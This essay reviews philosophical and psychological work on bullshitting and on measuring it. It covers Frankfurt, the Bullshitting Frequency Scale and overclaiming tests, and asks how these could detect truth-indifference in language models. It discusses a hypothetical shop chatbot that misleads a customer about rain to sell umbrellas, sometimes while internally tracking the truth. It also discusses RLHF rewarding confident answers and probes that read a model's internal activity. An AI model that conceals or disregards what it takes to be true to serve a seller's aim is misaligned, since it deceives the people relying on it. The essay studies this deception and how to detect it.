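# Adapting human measures of bullshitting to detect indifference to truth in language models

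## What separates a liar from a speaker who does not care about truth

Bullshitting, as philosophers and psychologists use the word, means speaking to make an impression or reach a goal with little or no regard for whether one's words are true. A liar, by contrast, says something he or she believes to be false. The distinction entered philosophy in 1986, and psychologists have since built questionnaires and tasks to measure bullshitting in people. Researchers have begun to adapt those instruments to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A false statement from a chatbot can have different causes. The model may contain the right answer but steer the user away from it, contain the right answer but not use it in producing the response, or contain no answer at all. It is not yet settled whether any test can tell these causes apart.

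The philosopher Harry Frankfurt (2005), in *On Bullshit*, the book version of his 1986 essay, describes lying as exacting. A liar wants to insert a particular falsehood at a specific point in someone's beliefs, so he needs a view of what is true at that point and has to fit the falsehood to the truths around it. The bullshitter doesn't have these constraints. He picks words that suit his purpose, and "his eye is not on the facts at all", except where they affect whether he will get away with it.

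Frankfurt's standard example is a Fourth of July orator who goes on about the greatness of the country and the divine guidance of its founders. The orator wants the crowd to think he is a patriot, not to change what they believe about American history. Whether his history is right makes no difference to that aim, and it may well be right. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which can be an exact copy of the real thing and still be wrong because of how it was made. Counting false statements therefore does not measure bullshitting, since the count would leave out a bullshitter who happened to be accurate and include an honest speaker who made a mistake.

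Frankfurt defines bullshit by indifference to truth, but his examples differ in whether the speaker knows the facts. In one, Fania Pascal, who knew the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, is recovering from a tonsil operation and tells him that she feels like a run-over dog. Wittgenstein answers in disgust that she doesn't know what such a dog feels. She doesn't, and on Frankfurt's reading her offence is that she made up the description without trying to get it right. *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars* (Stokke and Fallis, 2025) quotes a 2002 remark in which Frankfurt granted that an advertiser may choose his words without caring what is true and still happen to know that they are false, so that he bullshits and lies at once. Unlike Pascal, this advertiser has the facts and ignores them. Treating both cases as indifference does little harm to Frankfurt's argument, but the difference matters to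 anyone testing a language model, because a system that lacks information needs a different repair from one that has the information and does not use it.

The person on the receiving end has a stake in the difference between lies and bullshit too. Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, imagines a friend who wants everyone to think he is an insomniac and always understates his sleep. If he claims three hours, a listener who knows the habit can conclude that he slept longer. If the friend has no idea how long he slept and says "three" because it sounds low, the claim carries no information about the night at all. A lie keeps a connection to the truth, and whoever knows the connection can work backwards along it. (The Bullshit Index, a score for how loosely a model's claims go with its beliefs, rests on much the same thought.)

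### The politician who answers with an irrelevant truth

The philosopher Thomas Carson uses an example, quoted in Cova's *What's Wrong with Bullshit* (2024), to show that bullshitters can care a great deal about truth. A politician opposes abortion but does not want to lose voters who support abortion rights. An interviewer asks whether she would nominate Supreme Court justices who support Roe v. Wade, the 1973 ruling that protected a right to abortion. She replies that many things matter in a nomination, that the court is a venerable institution, and that the country needs outstanding people on it. She doesn't answer the question, but she takes care to say nothing false because she does not want anyone to catch her out on television.

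On Frankfurt's account, the politician is closer to the liar than to the orator, because she attends to the truth both to keep her sentences accurate and to keep her own position out of them. Carson says she is still bullshitting, and concludes that indifference to truth cannot be the essence of bullshit. Briciu notes that Carson counts some evasive answers as bullshit while others, such as Jörg Meibauer, do not, and that such disputes may never be resolved because the two sides disagree about which cases are bullshit. Psychologists have mostly avoided the dispute by measuring two kinds of bullshitting. Persuasive bullshitting is exaggerating one's knowledge, skills or attitudes to impress or convince people, and evasive bullshitting is talking around a question to avoid the consequences of a direct answer. The Bullshitting Frequency Scale, a questionnaire on how often people do either, scores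 them separately. This seems right, since the politician and the orator have little in common except that both are called bullshitters.

Cohen, in *Deeper into Bullshit*, looks for the fault in the text rather than in the speaker's state of mind. His target is academic prose that nobody can clarify without turning it into something no longer recognisable as what the author wrote. He offers a sufficient sign of such unclarity, which he credits to Arthur Brown. If adding or removing a "not" makes a statement no more or less plausible to a reader, the reader has grasped nothing in either version. For Cohen, a sincere disciple who repeats unclarifiable nonsense is therefore producing bullshit, while a speaker who is indifferent to truth but happens to say something clear and correct is not.

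The politician's statement easily passes Cohen's test for clarity, because "Many things matter in a nomination" is plain English and its negation sounds absurd. Cohen also recognises cases in which a sentence is clear but its point in context is not, though the politician's point is clear once one knows about the voters. Cohen would not see this as an objection, since he says that he and Frankfurt are interested in different things. Psychologists who ask people to rate the profundity of randomly generated sentences often cite Frankfurt, but their notion of bullshit is close to Cohen's. These ratings measure how gullible the audience is, and show little about whether a speaker knows better.

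In 2017 Andreas Stokke and Don Fallis tried to keep Frankfurt's link between bullshitting and truth while also covering Carson's case. They treat conversation as a shared inquiry into "questions under discussion". On their definition, as Cova sets it out, a speaker bullshits on a question when she offers something as an answer without caring whether it is an answer that her evidence suggests is true or one that it suggests is false. The politician fits this definition because, although she cares whether her sentences about the court are accurate, she has no interest in moving the interviewer's question towards any answer.

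But this definition is too broad in some cases and too narrow in others. Cova describes a man whose illness gives him good days and bad days, and who is so tired of being asked how he is that he always says "fine" without thinking. The definition makes him a bullshitter, along with anyone who says "fine" out of habit. It leaves out someone who spent two months typing survey results into a spreadsheet and writes on a CV that they were "responsible for data management, integration and integrity". Most people would call that line bullshit, even though it answers the question of what the applicant did and the applicant worded it with the facts in mind, to avoid being accused of lying. Cova returns to judging the output, as Cohen did, and calls a claim bullshit when it seems interesting but turns out on inspection not to be. The CV line also resembles paltering, which is misleading someone with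 literally true statements, so a test that checks only for falsehoods will miss it.

Stokke and Fallis returned to the problem in 2025 with a narrower proposal about liars. They argue that truth does not guide a speaker who would say the same thing for the same reasons whether she believed it true or false. They apply this test to two ordinary liars. Jerry wants to stay home and watch television, so he turns down a dinner invitation by saying that he is eating with his mother. Louise wants to sell an umbrella to Tom, who is going to Chicago, so she tells him that it always rains there at that time of year, although she believes the opposite. If Jerry had really had plans with his mother, he would have mentioned them because they were true. Louise would have talked about rain to sell the umbrella whether or not she believed what she said, so she is bullshitting as well as lying, while Jerry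 is only lying.

They put this forward tentatively and raise the obvious objection themselves, that if Louise believed what she said about the rain, she might say it because it was true. They reply that one could still fairly rebuke her with "you're just saying that to sell the umbrella", whereas the matching rebuke would not fit a truthful Jerry. This reply depends heavily on how one fills in the story. They concede that a Jerry whose overriding aim was to avoid dinner at that house would arguably be bullshitting too. The politician now gets the opposite verdict from the one their 2017 definition gave her, because she would drop any sentence she believed to be false.

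The 2025 test is still the most useful one for measurement because it specifies something an experimenter can vary. But Jerry and Louise each say the same sentence in both situations, and only their reasons differ, so someone who observed only their words could not tell them apart.

### Whether a language model can be indifferent

A language model produces text by estimating what comes next. Landes uses the fragment "I knocked my pencil off of my", for which a model might give "desk" a probability of 50%, "table" 10% and "notebook" 5%. The program picks one of the more likely words, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Researchers can use the same probabilities to measure which answer the model favors on a factual question. If the possible replies are "yes" and "no", the probability the model gives to each is its answer probability, which researchers can read before the model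 writes anything.

Developers then usually train the model further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes it towards answers that people rate highly. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes the usual three stages. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. Next, they have people compare pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which one people prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. DeVilling argues that raters favour fluent, confident answers over admissions of doubt, so the process rewards appearing reliable and gives truth no weight. The claim about truth is too strong, because raters mark down errors they spot, and so the process rewards truth where they can check it. But raters often cannot check, and in those cases DeVilling's concern still applies.

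DeVilling also distinguishes the confidence in a model's probabilities from the confidence its sentences convey. Suppose a model answers fifty trivia questions with 70% confidence in each and gets thirty-five right. Its probabilities are well calibrated. But if it writes every answer as "The answer is X", with no hedge, the user can't tell that it was only 70% confident.

In the 2024 paper "ChatGPT is bullshit", the Glasgow philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater apply Frankfurt's term to language models. They call an utterance bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to its truth. It is hard bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about what he is up to, as when a politician who only wants power pretends to have deep principles, and soft bullshit if he has no such intention. In *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, Humphries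 concludes that language models are at least soft bullshitters, because they cannot care about the truth. If they had intentions, which he doubts, they would be hard bullshitters, because they would mean to pass off their text as a human being's.

*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* argues that accusing language models of bullshitting is a category mistake, because Frankfurt was writing about agents who hold beliefs and take an attitude to the truth. On this view, calling a language model indifferent is like calling a mathematical function indifferent to its output. Fisher (2024) adds that even if indifference is merely the absence of any attitude, as Hicks and his colleagues hold, a system without intentions may still not count as saying anything. Wind in the trees can sound like "shhh", and stones on a beach can spell "hi", without anyone having spoken or bullshitted.

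Fisher redescribes bullshitting so that it does not require a mind. People ask a chatbot for facts, and it returns sentences that anyone can judge true or false. Unlike the wind, it was built to do this, so one can ask whether anything in the process took account of truth. On her definition, a model bullshits when it answers a request for facts with such sentences without first assessing whether they are true or false. DeVilling similarly judges a model's output by its function as a claim to knowledge, without assuming anything about mental states.

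Fisher's version is useful because a model can fail to meet it. She asked ChatGPT about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond. In October 2023, it gave a cheerful account of the accident that included onlookers and photographers. In November, it answered the same prompt by saying that no such incident was on record. Two conversations prove little about why the answer changed, but they are the right kind of evidence. Hicks, Humphries and Slater's argument leaves no room for such evidence because it counts every model's answers on every topic as bullshit by definition, even the accurate ones. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, goes further and argues that their critique has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims.

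The fact that developers trained a model to predict words also does not show that it is indifferent to truth. A record of which statements are true might well help with prediction, so the model may have learned one in training. Fisher qualifies her claim that models do not assess truth with "as far as we know", and says that the later steps of the calculation are opaque. Experiments are needed to find out whether such a record exists and whether the output depends on it. These experiments require only working definitions of belief and aim. A model's belief can be an estimate of what it takes to be true, drawn from its answer probabilities, its answers when nothing pushes it either way, or its internal workings. Its aim can be whatever its training or instructions reward. Neither definition requires the model to feel or care about anything, or settles whether it could.

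### Four profiles behind one sentence

If a shop's chatbot took Louise's place, Tom might ask it, "Will I need an umbrella in Chicago?" and it might reply, "It is always raining there at this time of year." At least four states could produce that reply.

| Profile | What the model holds about the weather | Why the sentence comes out |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Sincere | It takes the season to be wet, rightly or wrongly | The reply reports what the model takes to be true |
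| (b) Tracks the truth and conceals it | It has a record that the season is dry | The record shapes the reply, which keeps Tom from learning that he needs no umbrella |
| (c) Tracks the truth, but its statements do not depend on it | It has the same record of a dry season | The sentence sells umbrellas, and would come out for the same reason if the season were wet |
| (d) Holds no record of the truth on the matter | Nothing that bears on Chicago's weather either way | The sentence is a likely or well-rewarded thing to write at that point |

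Tracking the truth means holding an internal record that varies with whether a statement is true. Speakers are truth-indifferent if their statements do not depend on what they take to be true. This covers both (c) and (d), though in (d) only because the speaker has no such record for the statements to depend on. Frankfurt's knowing advertiser belongs in (c), and Pascal, who said she felt like a run-over dog, belongs in (d). Carson's politician belongs in (b), despite saying nothing false.

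A knowing falsehood, meaning a statement that the model making it takes to be false, occurs in both (b) and (c), so finding one does not show that the model was hiding anything. The border between these two profiles is the hardest to observe. A concealing chatbot may be detectable from its wording, for instance if it quotes rainfall figures in a wet season and drops them in a dry one, while the indifferent chatbot gives the same pitch all year. But a concealing chatbot that used the same sentence in every season would differ from the indifferent one only in what produced the sentence, which is the same problem as with Jerry and Louise.

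An honest mistake (a) can also look just like an invention (d). A model with a settled wrong belief would probably give the same wrong answer however the user phrases the question, while a model with no record would probably change its answer, though a strong habit of phrasing could keep an invented answer steady too. Having no record is not a fault in itself, since "I don't know" would have been a good reply to Tom.

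A profile applies to a model only on a particular topic and under particular conditions. A shop's chatbot might be sincere about the price of an umbrella and indifferent to the truth about the weather. It might have no record of when a customer's parcel will arrive and still name a day. A new instruction from the shop could also change its profile. Reporting only that a model "is a bullshitter" therefore leaves out the topic and conditions to which the finding applies.

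Because a model's words alone cannot settle which profile it fits, some researchers examine its internal activity, the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and producing the next word. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some property from those numbers, such as whether the statement in the prompt is true. If the probe succeeds on statements that were not in its training data, the information is present in the activity. The model may still not use that information to produce its output, and (c) differs from (a) and (b) in whether the model does.

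Psychologists judge any instrument, whether a questionnaire or a probe, by its reliability and its validity. A reliable instrument should give the same person much the same score a month later, and items meant to measure the same thing should agree. A valid instrument measures what its makers intended. Part of the evidence for validity is convergent, meaning that different measures of one trait agree, and part is discriminant, meaning that measures of different traits do not correlate too strongly. An instrument for bullshitting is most likely to fail on discriminant validity. For example, a questionnaire could give consistent scores but actually measure how often people lie.

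## A questionnaire on how often people bullshit

The Bullshitting Frequency Scale is a twelve-item questionnaire on which people report how often they stretch the truth and on what occasions. In *The Bullshitting Frequency Scale*, Littrell, Risko and Fugelsang (2020) describe how they built it and tried to show that it measures something other than lying. Earlier research often did not distinguish bullshitting from lying. For example, in a classic 1996 study of everyday lying, Bella DePaulo and her colleagues counted evasions and simple exaggerations as lies, along with outright falsehoods.

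Respondents report how often they "embellish, exaggerate, or otherwise stretch the truth just a little" with other people, according to the instructions reproduced on PsyToolkit, a website for running psychological tests. The word "bullshit" does not appear in the questionnaire. Each item names an occasion, such as "When I know it will be easy to get away with it," and respondents choose "never" (1), "rarely" (2), "occasionally / sometimes" (3), "frequently" (4) or "a lot / all the time" (5). They do not have to recall particular incidents.

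### How eighteen items became twelve

Littrell and his colleagues wrote 18 items based on definitions of bullshitting from philosophy and linguistics. They gave the items to American and Canadian adults on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. After they removed people who failed attention checks or whose answers looked automated, 361 remained. They dropped one item because its answers were too skewed and ran a factor analysis on the other 17.

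Factor analysis looks for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. Suppose people who often stretch the truth to impress others also tend to do it to fit in, but neither answer helps much to predict whether they do it to dodge a question. The simplest explanation would be two underlying tendencies, one behind the first two answers and another behind the third. Statisticians call such a tendency a factor, and an item's loading measures how closely its answers follow that factor.

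In this sample, one factor accounted for 54% of the variation in the answers, about as much as nine of the 17 items would contribute on their own. A second accounted for 6.5%, or 1.11 items' worth, just above the customary minimum of one for keeping a factor. Littrell and colleagues kept both factors, then cut items that were redundant or had loadings below .5. That left eight items on the first factor and four on the second.

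The first factor is called persuasive bullshitting. Its items include "When I want others to see me as more intelligent or knowledgeable" and "By pretending to know more about a topic than I actually do". The second is called evasive bullshitting, with items such as "When I don't want to tell someone what I really think". Each subscale score is the mean of its items, and the overall score is the mean of the two subscale scores, so the longer subscale does not dominate. A person who averages 2 on the persuasive items and 4 on the evasive ones gets an overall score of 3, whereas a plain average of all twelve answers would be 2.67. In the second study, the average scores were 2.48 for persuasive and 2.65 for evasive bullshitting, roughly halfway between "rarely" and "occasionally".

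The next step was a confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher specifies in advance which items belong to which factor and calculates how closely that model reproduces the observed correlations. The total misfit (the chi-squared statistic) was 243.88 with one factor and 128.59 with two, although the two-factor model has only one more number to estimate, the correlation between the factors. Two other measures are easier to compare across samples. The comparative fit index (CFI) is 1 for a perfect model, and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is 0. Blötner (2024), in *Interactions Between Machiavellianism and Verbal Reasoning in “Bullshit” Production*, uses common rules of thumb, under which a CFI above .95 is good and above .90 sufficient, and an RMSEA below .06 is good and below .10 sufficient.

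Littrell and colleagues ran their first confirmatory analysis on the same 361 people whose answers had suggested the two factors, so it was a weak test. But they found the same two-factor structure in two new samples. *Everybody Bullshits Sometimes* (Čavojová and Brezina, 2021) then found it in a Slovak translation answered by 666 adults aged 19 to 84.

| Sample | Items | Correlation between subscales | One factor (CFI, RMSEA) | Two factors (CFI, RMSEA) |
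|---|---|---|---|---|
| Littrell and colleagues, first study, 361 people | Original | .68 | .92, .10 | .97, .06 |
| Second study, 317 people | Original | .67 | .90, .11 | .96, .07 |
| Third study, 300 people | Revised | .62 | .86, .14 | .96, .07 |
| Čavojová and Brezina, 666 people | Original, in Slovak | .76 | .95, .08 | .98, .06 |

A two-factor model fit better than a one-factor model every time, though in Slovakia the one-factor model would have been acceptable on its own. People who bullshit to impress usually also bullshit to evade. The two subscales overlapped less, correlating at .47, among Blötner's 525 participants in Germany, who were mostly young and recruited largely through universities. The scale's developers recommend entering the subscales separately in regression models instead of using the overall score.

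Littrell and colleagues replaced three of the twelve items in the third study, which lowered the correlation between the factors themselves from .76 in the first study to .59. They removed the items about stretching the truth to achieve a goal, to avoid giving a direct answer and to bluff one's way out of a conversation. The new items were about stretching the truth to change someone's mind, to stay out of trouble and to avoid hurting someone's feelings.

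People answer the items within each subscale consistently. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency with a maximum of 1, was .92 for the persuasive items and .81 for the evasive ones in the first study. However, Littrell and colleagues did not give the scale to the same people twice, so they did not test whether a person's score is stable from month to month.

The overall score correlated at −.48 with a questionnaire on honesty and at −.62 with one on sincerity, which is evidence of convergent validity. People who say they often stretch the truth also tend to describe themselves as less honest and less sincere. One would expect this from a scale that measures bullshitting, but also from one that measures lying.

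### Bullshitting scores and lying scores

To separate bullshitting from lying, Littrell and colleagues recruited 317 more people and gave them both the new scale and an existing one on lying, the *Lying in Everyday Situations (LiES) scale* (Hart, Jones and colleagues, 2019). The LiES scale has 14 statements that respondents rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Seven concern relational lying, which people do to avoid conflict, hide something shameful or be kind, for example "I tell lies in order to spare another's feelings." The other seven concern lying to hurt people, to take revenge or for fun, which Hart and colleagues call vindictive lying and Littrell and colleagues call antisocial lying.

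The researchers then compared four models of all 26 items. The first put every item on one factor, and the second had one factor for bullshitting and one for lying. The third split lying into its two subscales, and the fourth also split bullshitting into two. The four-factor model fit best, with a CFI of .91 and an RMSEA of .08, which is sufficient but not good by Blötner's rules. Littrell and colleagues conclude that the two questionnaires measure distinct things.

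That result is weaker than it sounds. The two questionnaires use different answer formats, one for frequency and one for agreement, and this alone tends to make their items load on separate factors. The lying scale's two subscales, relational and vindictive lying, also correlate at only .34, while relational lying correlates with the overall bullshitting score at .61. A person's bullshitting score therefore predicts how often they tell ordinary social lies much better than their vindictive lying score does. A model with separate factors could fit better even if bullshitting were only a mild form of relational lying.

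The overall scores for bullshitting and lying correlate at .65, so they share about 42% of their variance (.65 squared). Random error in the answers makes the two traits look less alike than they are. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two questionnaires' reliabilities, .92 and .91, which gives about .71, or half the variance. Littrell and colleagues acknowledge a substantial overlap. It leaves room for a separate trait, but it's a lot for two things that are supposed to differ in kind.

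Some of the overlap between the bullshitting and lying scales is visible in their items. A person who stretches the truth "When being fully honest would be harmful or embarrassing" would almost have to agree that they lie to hide shameful things about themselves. The revised item about hurting another person's feelings is even closer to its counterpart on the lying scale, but Littrell and colleagues compared the two scales before they added that item.

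The subscales do differ in how they relate to antisocial lying. Littrell and colleagues calculated partial correlations, which show how strongly one subscale is related to a third measure when the other subscale is held constant. Persuasive bullshitting still correlated with antisocial lying at .35, but evasive bullshitting correlated at only .01. People who mainly talk around awkward questions do not seem especially inclined to lie out of spite. Both subscales still correlated with relational lying (.32 and .28).

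The same participants filled in a questionnaire on how morally acceptable they find lying. Finding lying more acceptable correlated at .40 with bullshitting scores and .54 with lying scores. Littrell and colleagues take this to mean that frequent bullshitters find lying less acceptable than frequent liars do, which would support the idea that bullshitters stop "just short of lying".

The correlations do not show this. Both are positive, so people who bullshit more tend to find lying *more* acceptable than people who bullshit less. The lower correlation means only that bullshitting scores predict people's views of lying less well than lying scores do. It is not evidence that any group of bullshitters disapproves of lying. The study had no separate groups of bullshitters and liars to compare, since the same 317 people supplied both scores, and those who scored high on one tended to score high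 on the other.

The gap between .40 and .54 is probably not a fluke. Littrell and colleagues tested it with Fisher's transformation, which rescales correlations so that their sampling error is about the same size at any value. On that scale .54 becomes 0.604 and .40 becomes 0.424, a difference of 0.180. If the correlations came from two separate samples of 317 people, the expected error of the difference would be the square root of 2/314, or about 0.080, and dividing the difference by this error gives the reported z of 2.26. But both correlations come from the same sample. Chance differences in who took part would tend to move them in the same direction, so the gap between them varies less than the formula assumes. A formula that accounts for the overlap gives a z of about 3.45, so the published test is conservative.

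Even a real gap could be due to the wording of the questionnaires. Every statement on the lying scale contains the word "lie" or "lies", and the acceptability questionnaire is also about lying, whereas the bullshitting items refer to stretching the truth a little. Someone who is comfortable calling their own behaviour lying will probably score higher on the first two for that reason alone.

Littrell and colleagues compared the scales on three other measures. Self-regard had a stronger negative correlation with lying (−.37) than with bullshitting (−.22). For open-mindedness and cognitive ability, the differences were too small to tell apart from chance.

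### What people say they would do in an awkward situation

In the third study, Littrell and colleagues added a task meant to come closer to behaviour, which they called the social decision task. The 300 people who completed it each read four short stories about common social situations. After each story, they rated how likely they would be to give a truthful reply, a lie and an evasive reply in real life, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("yes, definitely"). Blötner illustrates this sort of choice with an example from earlier research. Someone gives you an ugly sweater and asks whether you like it. You could say no, claim to love it, or say only that the present is kind and thoughtful.

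Evasive replies had the highest average rating, 3.69, compared with 3.02 for lies and 2.08 for the truth. If the evasive subscale measures what its name suggests, people who score high on it should be especially likely to choose the evasive reply. Scores on the subscale had a correlation of only .12 with choosing the evasive reply, which is less than 2% of the variance, and .39 with choosing the lie.

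So the subscale for evading did a much better job of predicting who would lie than who would evade. Ratings of the evasive replies were somewhat less consistent across the four stories than ratings of the lies, and this would weaken their correlations a little, but nowhere near enough to close such a gap. Persuasive bullshitting had almost the same correlation with choosing the lie, at .40. (The paper prints the figure for the overall score as −.44, which must be a misprint, since both halves of the scale correlate positively with lying.)

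Littrell and colleagues base their argument on partial correlations instead. With the other subscale held constant, persuasive bullshitting correlates positively with truthful replies (.15) and negatively with evasive ones (−.13), while evasive bullshitting shows the reverse (−.17 and .17). They call this a complete dissociation. The pattern does suggest that the subscales are not interchangeable, but all four correlations are small, and three of them were indistinguishable from zero before the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, evasive bullshitting correlated at least as strongly with lying (.19) as with evasive replies.

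It is odd that persuasive bullshitters lean towards the truth at all. Littrell and colleagues suggest that these people may lack the mental agility to invent a good evasive answer quickly, and so fall back on simple truths or white lies. This explanation doesn't fit the task well, because participants only had to rate an evasive reply they were given. They were also rating what they *would* do, so the task is another self-report. It shows that people's answers about imagined situations match their answers about their habits, though the match is weakest where it should have been strongest.

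### Whether the scale measures indifference to truth

None of the twelve items mentions indifference. The instructions ask about stretching the truth, which means departing from it, and the items list occasions on which people do so. Frankfurt's Fourth of July orator is indifferent to the truth of what he says about the founders, but if his account happened to be accurate, he could honestly answer "never". A careful liar who shades the facts to get what he wants would score high.

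One item in the draft scale came closer to Frankfurt's idea. It was about stretching the truth "Regardless of whether I actually know what I'm talking about". Littrell and colleagues dropped it before the factor analysis because its answers were skewed. The z-score for skew was 6.77, far above the usual cut-offs, but this score grows with sample size as well as with skewness. With 361 people, it corresponds to a skewness of about 0.9, which is moderate. The positive sign suggests that answers bunched towards "never", as they would for any behaviour that few people admit to. The skew was a reason to treat the item with care in the statistics, but it didn't show that the item measured the wrong thing.

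Littrell and colleagues did not set out to measure pure indifference. They doubt that anyone can intend to mislead people about himself while being wholly unconcerned with the truth, so they prefer to speak of a "loose concern" for it. They also wanted to cover evasion, where the speaker often cares very much about the truth. Their scale therefore combines different states of mind in one score. Someone who stretches the truth to avoid saying what they really think is concealing something, which is profile (b) in the earlier table of four. Someone who joins a discussion without being well informed may have no view to conceal, and is closer to (d). Louise, the umbrella seller who would have praised the Chicago rain whatever she believed, could tick the item about changing someone's mind, but so could an ordinary liar. A high score does not distinguish between these cases in people, and it would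 not do so in a language model.

Scores on the scale correlate with traits that suggest deliberate manipulation at least as much as indifference to truth. In the most recent validation evidence, Janičík and Čavojová (2025), in *A Better Bullshitter Does Not Have to Be a Bigger Bullshitter*, gave the scale to 390 Slovak adults together with a questionnaire on three unpleasant personality traits. Persuasive bullshitting correlated at .40 with Machiavellianism, a strategic and cynical approach to other people, at .44 with psychopathy and at .27 with narcissism. A Machiavellian who manipulates people has to keep track of what they know and what would give him away, which sounds more like Frankfurt's liar than his bullshitter.

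The evasive subscale correlated with Machiavellianism nearly as strongly, at .38. Blötner divided that trait into approach (pursuing advantages at others' expense) and avoidance (distrusting people and guarding against harm). Avoidance correlated more strongly with the persuasive subscale (.28) than with the evasive one (.17), although one would expect the opposite.

In Janičík and Čavojová's study, the scale agreed with another questionnaire but with neither of two tasks. In one task, participants wrote explanations of concepts that do not exist, and students rated how convincing these were. The ratings did not correlate with either subscale (.00 and .05). This is only weak evidence against the scale, since people can bullshit well but rarely, or constantly but badly. However, scale scores also failed to predict overclaiming (claiming to know things that do not exist), which Littrell and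 colleagues had found to correlate weakly with persuasive bullshitting.

Čavojová and Brezina's Slovak study comes closest to a direct test of regard for truth. Participants rated how far six arguments about migration and multiculturalism, three favourable and three unfavourable, rested on easily checked facts. Most people rated the arguments on their own side as more factual, a tendency called myside bias. The researchers expected this bias to be stronger in persuasive bullshitters, who supposedly care less whether the arguments they like are based on facts.

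They report that persuasive bullshitters showed more of this bias, but their analysis suggests the opposite. Their index was the rating of the favourable arguments minus that of the unfavourable ones, so a higher score means only that a person found the favourable side more factual, whichever side that person was on. The bias shows up in how steeply the index rises with a person's attitude. The slope was about 1.86 for people one standard deviation below the average in persuasive bullshitting and about 1.32 for those one standard deviation above it, so persuasive bullshitters' opinions affected their judgement of the facts somewhat less than other people's did. Careless answering could also flatten the slope, so this doesn't show that they value the truth more, but the one prediction based on their supposed indifference to it failed.

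People might also bullshit when reporting how often they bullshit. Littrell and colleagues offer several replies to this worry. In other research, only a small proportion of people report frequent dishonesty, which fits Littrell and colleagues' own data. People's ratings of their own honesty agree well with ratings by others who know them. In earlier studies, people who admitted to more dishonesty were also more likely to cheat when given the chance. And in Littrell and colleagues' own data, people with higher persuasive scores also tended to overclaim more on a task.

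The first reply is weak, because a survey would also find few frequent liars if people hid their dishonesty. Agreement with other people's ratings is better evidence, though it concerns honesty in general. The link with cheating exists but can be weak. *From vulnerability to duplicity*, a 2025 study of deception and childhood adversity, found a correlation of only .149 between the number of big lies people said they told and cheating on a word puzzle. The link with overclaiming did not replicate in Slovakia.

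Even honest respondents may misjudge how often they bullshit. Čavojová and Brezina point out that the scale depends on people's self-knowledge as well as their willingness to tell the truth. People can only report talking beyond what they know if they notice it, and someone who never checks may not notice and so answer "rarely" in good faith. If so, the scale will miss some of the people who best fit Frankfurt's description, because they pay no attention to whether what they say is true.

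Work with the scale offers some indirect support for this. In his doctoral thesis, *The psychology of bullshitting*, Littrell found that people who report more persuasive bullshitting are also more easily taken in by misleading information, even after he controlled for cognitive ability and thinking style. People who cannot spot nonsense from others will presumably miss some of their own, and may pass on falsehoods they sincerely believe.

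Čavojová and Brezina would like to measure bullshitting through behaviour instead of self-report, but they think this would be difficult too. To decide whether a statement is bullshit, a researcher would have to know what the speaker was trying to do, and even the speaker may not know.

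## Tasks that catch people claiming knowledge they lack

Some psychologists test for overclaiming rather than rely on people's accounts of their own bullshitting. They mix fictitious names and concepts into a list of real ones and ask people how familiar they are with each.

In 1972, Phillips and Clancy tried something like this in a consumer survey, although every item on their list was fictitious. *The Over-Claiming Technique* (Paulhus, Harms and colleagues, 2003) turned the idea into a test, the Over-Claiming Questionnaire. The full version has 150 items in ten categories, including fine arts, physical sciences and consumer products. People rate each item from 0 (never heard of it) to 6 (know it very well). Three of the 15 items in each category do not exist, so the correct rating for those 30 items is always 0.

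### Knowledge and the readiness to claim it

The obvious score is the number of fictitious terms a person claims to know. Paulhus and colleagues objected that it leaves out answers about real terms, which overclaimers presumably inflate too. They also noted that it tends to rise with the number of real terms a person claims, so a high score may reflect broad knowledge rather than overclaiming. They borrowed a better method from signal detection theory, which deals with yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty.

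In this theory, each term gives the reader some feeling of familiarity. Real terms feel more familiar on average, but some fictitious terms feel more familiar than some real ones. The reader claims to know a term when the feeling is stronger than some threshold. Their answers therefore depend on how different real and fictitious terms feel to them, which reflects their knowledge, and on where they set the threshold.

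Both can be worked out from two proportions. The hit rate, H, is the share of real terms that a person claims to know, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of fictitious ones. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(.50) is 0, z(.80) is .84 and z(.20) is −.84. The two scores are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

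Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average real term and the average fictitious one. Bias, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative c means that the person readily claims to know terms, and a positive c means that they hold back.

Suppose Ana claims to know 80% of the real terms and 20% of the fictitious ones. Since z(.80) is .84 and z(.20) is −.84, her d′ is 1.68 and her c is 0. Ben claims 90% of the real terms and 50% of the fictitious ones. Since z(.90) is 1.28 and z(.50) is 0, his d′ is 1.28 and his c is −.64. Ben is worse than Ana at telling real terms from fictitious ones, and he claims more terms because his threshold for claiming knowledge is lower. On a list with no fictitious terms, he would look better informed than Ana.

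Paulhus and colleagues reverse the sign of c, so that a high score means more claiming. To convert seven-point ratings into yes-or-no answers, they counted any rating above 0 as a claim, then any rating above 1, and so on through six cutoffs, and averaged the results. At the loosest cutoff, which counts even faint familiarity as a claim, 137 students at a Canadian university claimed 44% of the real terms and 25% of the fictitious ones. A student with exactly those rates would have a d′ of .52 and, before the reversal, a c of .41, which is on the cautious side even though the student claimed a quarter of the fictitious terms.

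The two scores predicted different things, as they should. Sensitivity predicted IQ, with a standardised regression coefficient of .52, compared with .17 for bias. Bias predicted narcissism (.35) and how boastful and egotistical students seemed to the other members of their discussion group after seven weekly meetings (.35). In a pilot with 44 students, bias scores taken eight weeks apart correlated at .80, so the tendency seems fairly stable.

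### Whether overclaimers believe their claims

Bias also predicted self-deceptive enhancement (.30), which measures flattering beliefs that people sincerely hold about themselves. It did not predict impression management, which measures deliberate attempts to look good to others. Many of the students who claimed to know fictitious terms may therefore have believed they had heard of them. If so, they were sincere but wrong, which is profile (a) in the earlier table, and were not bullshitting.

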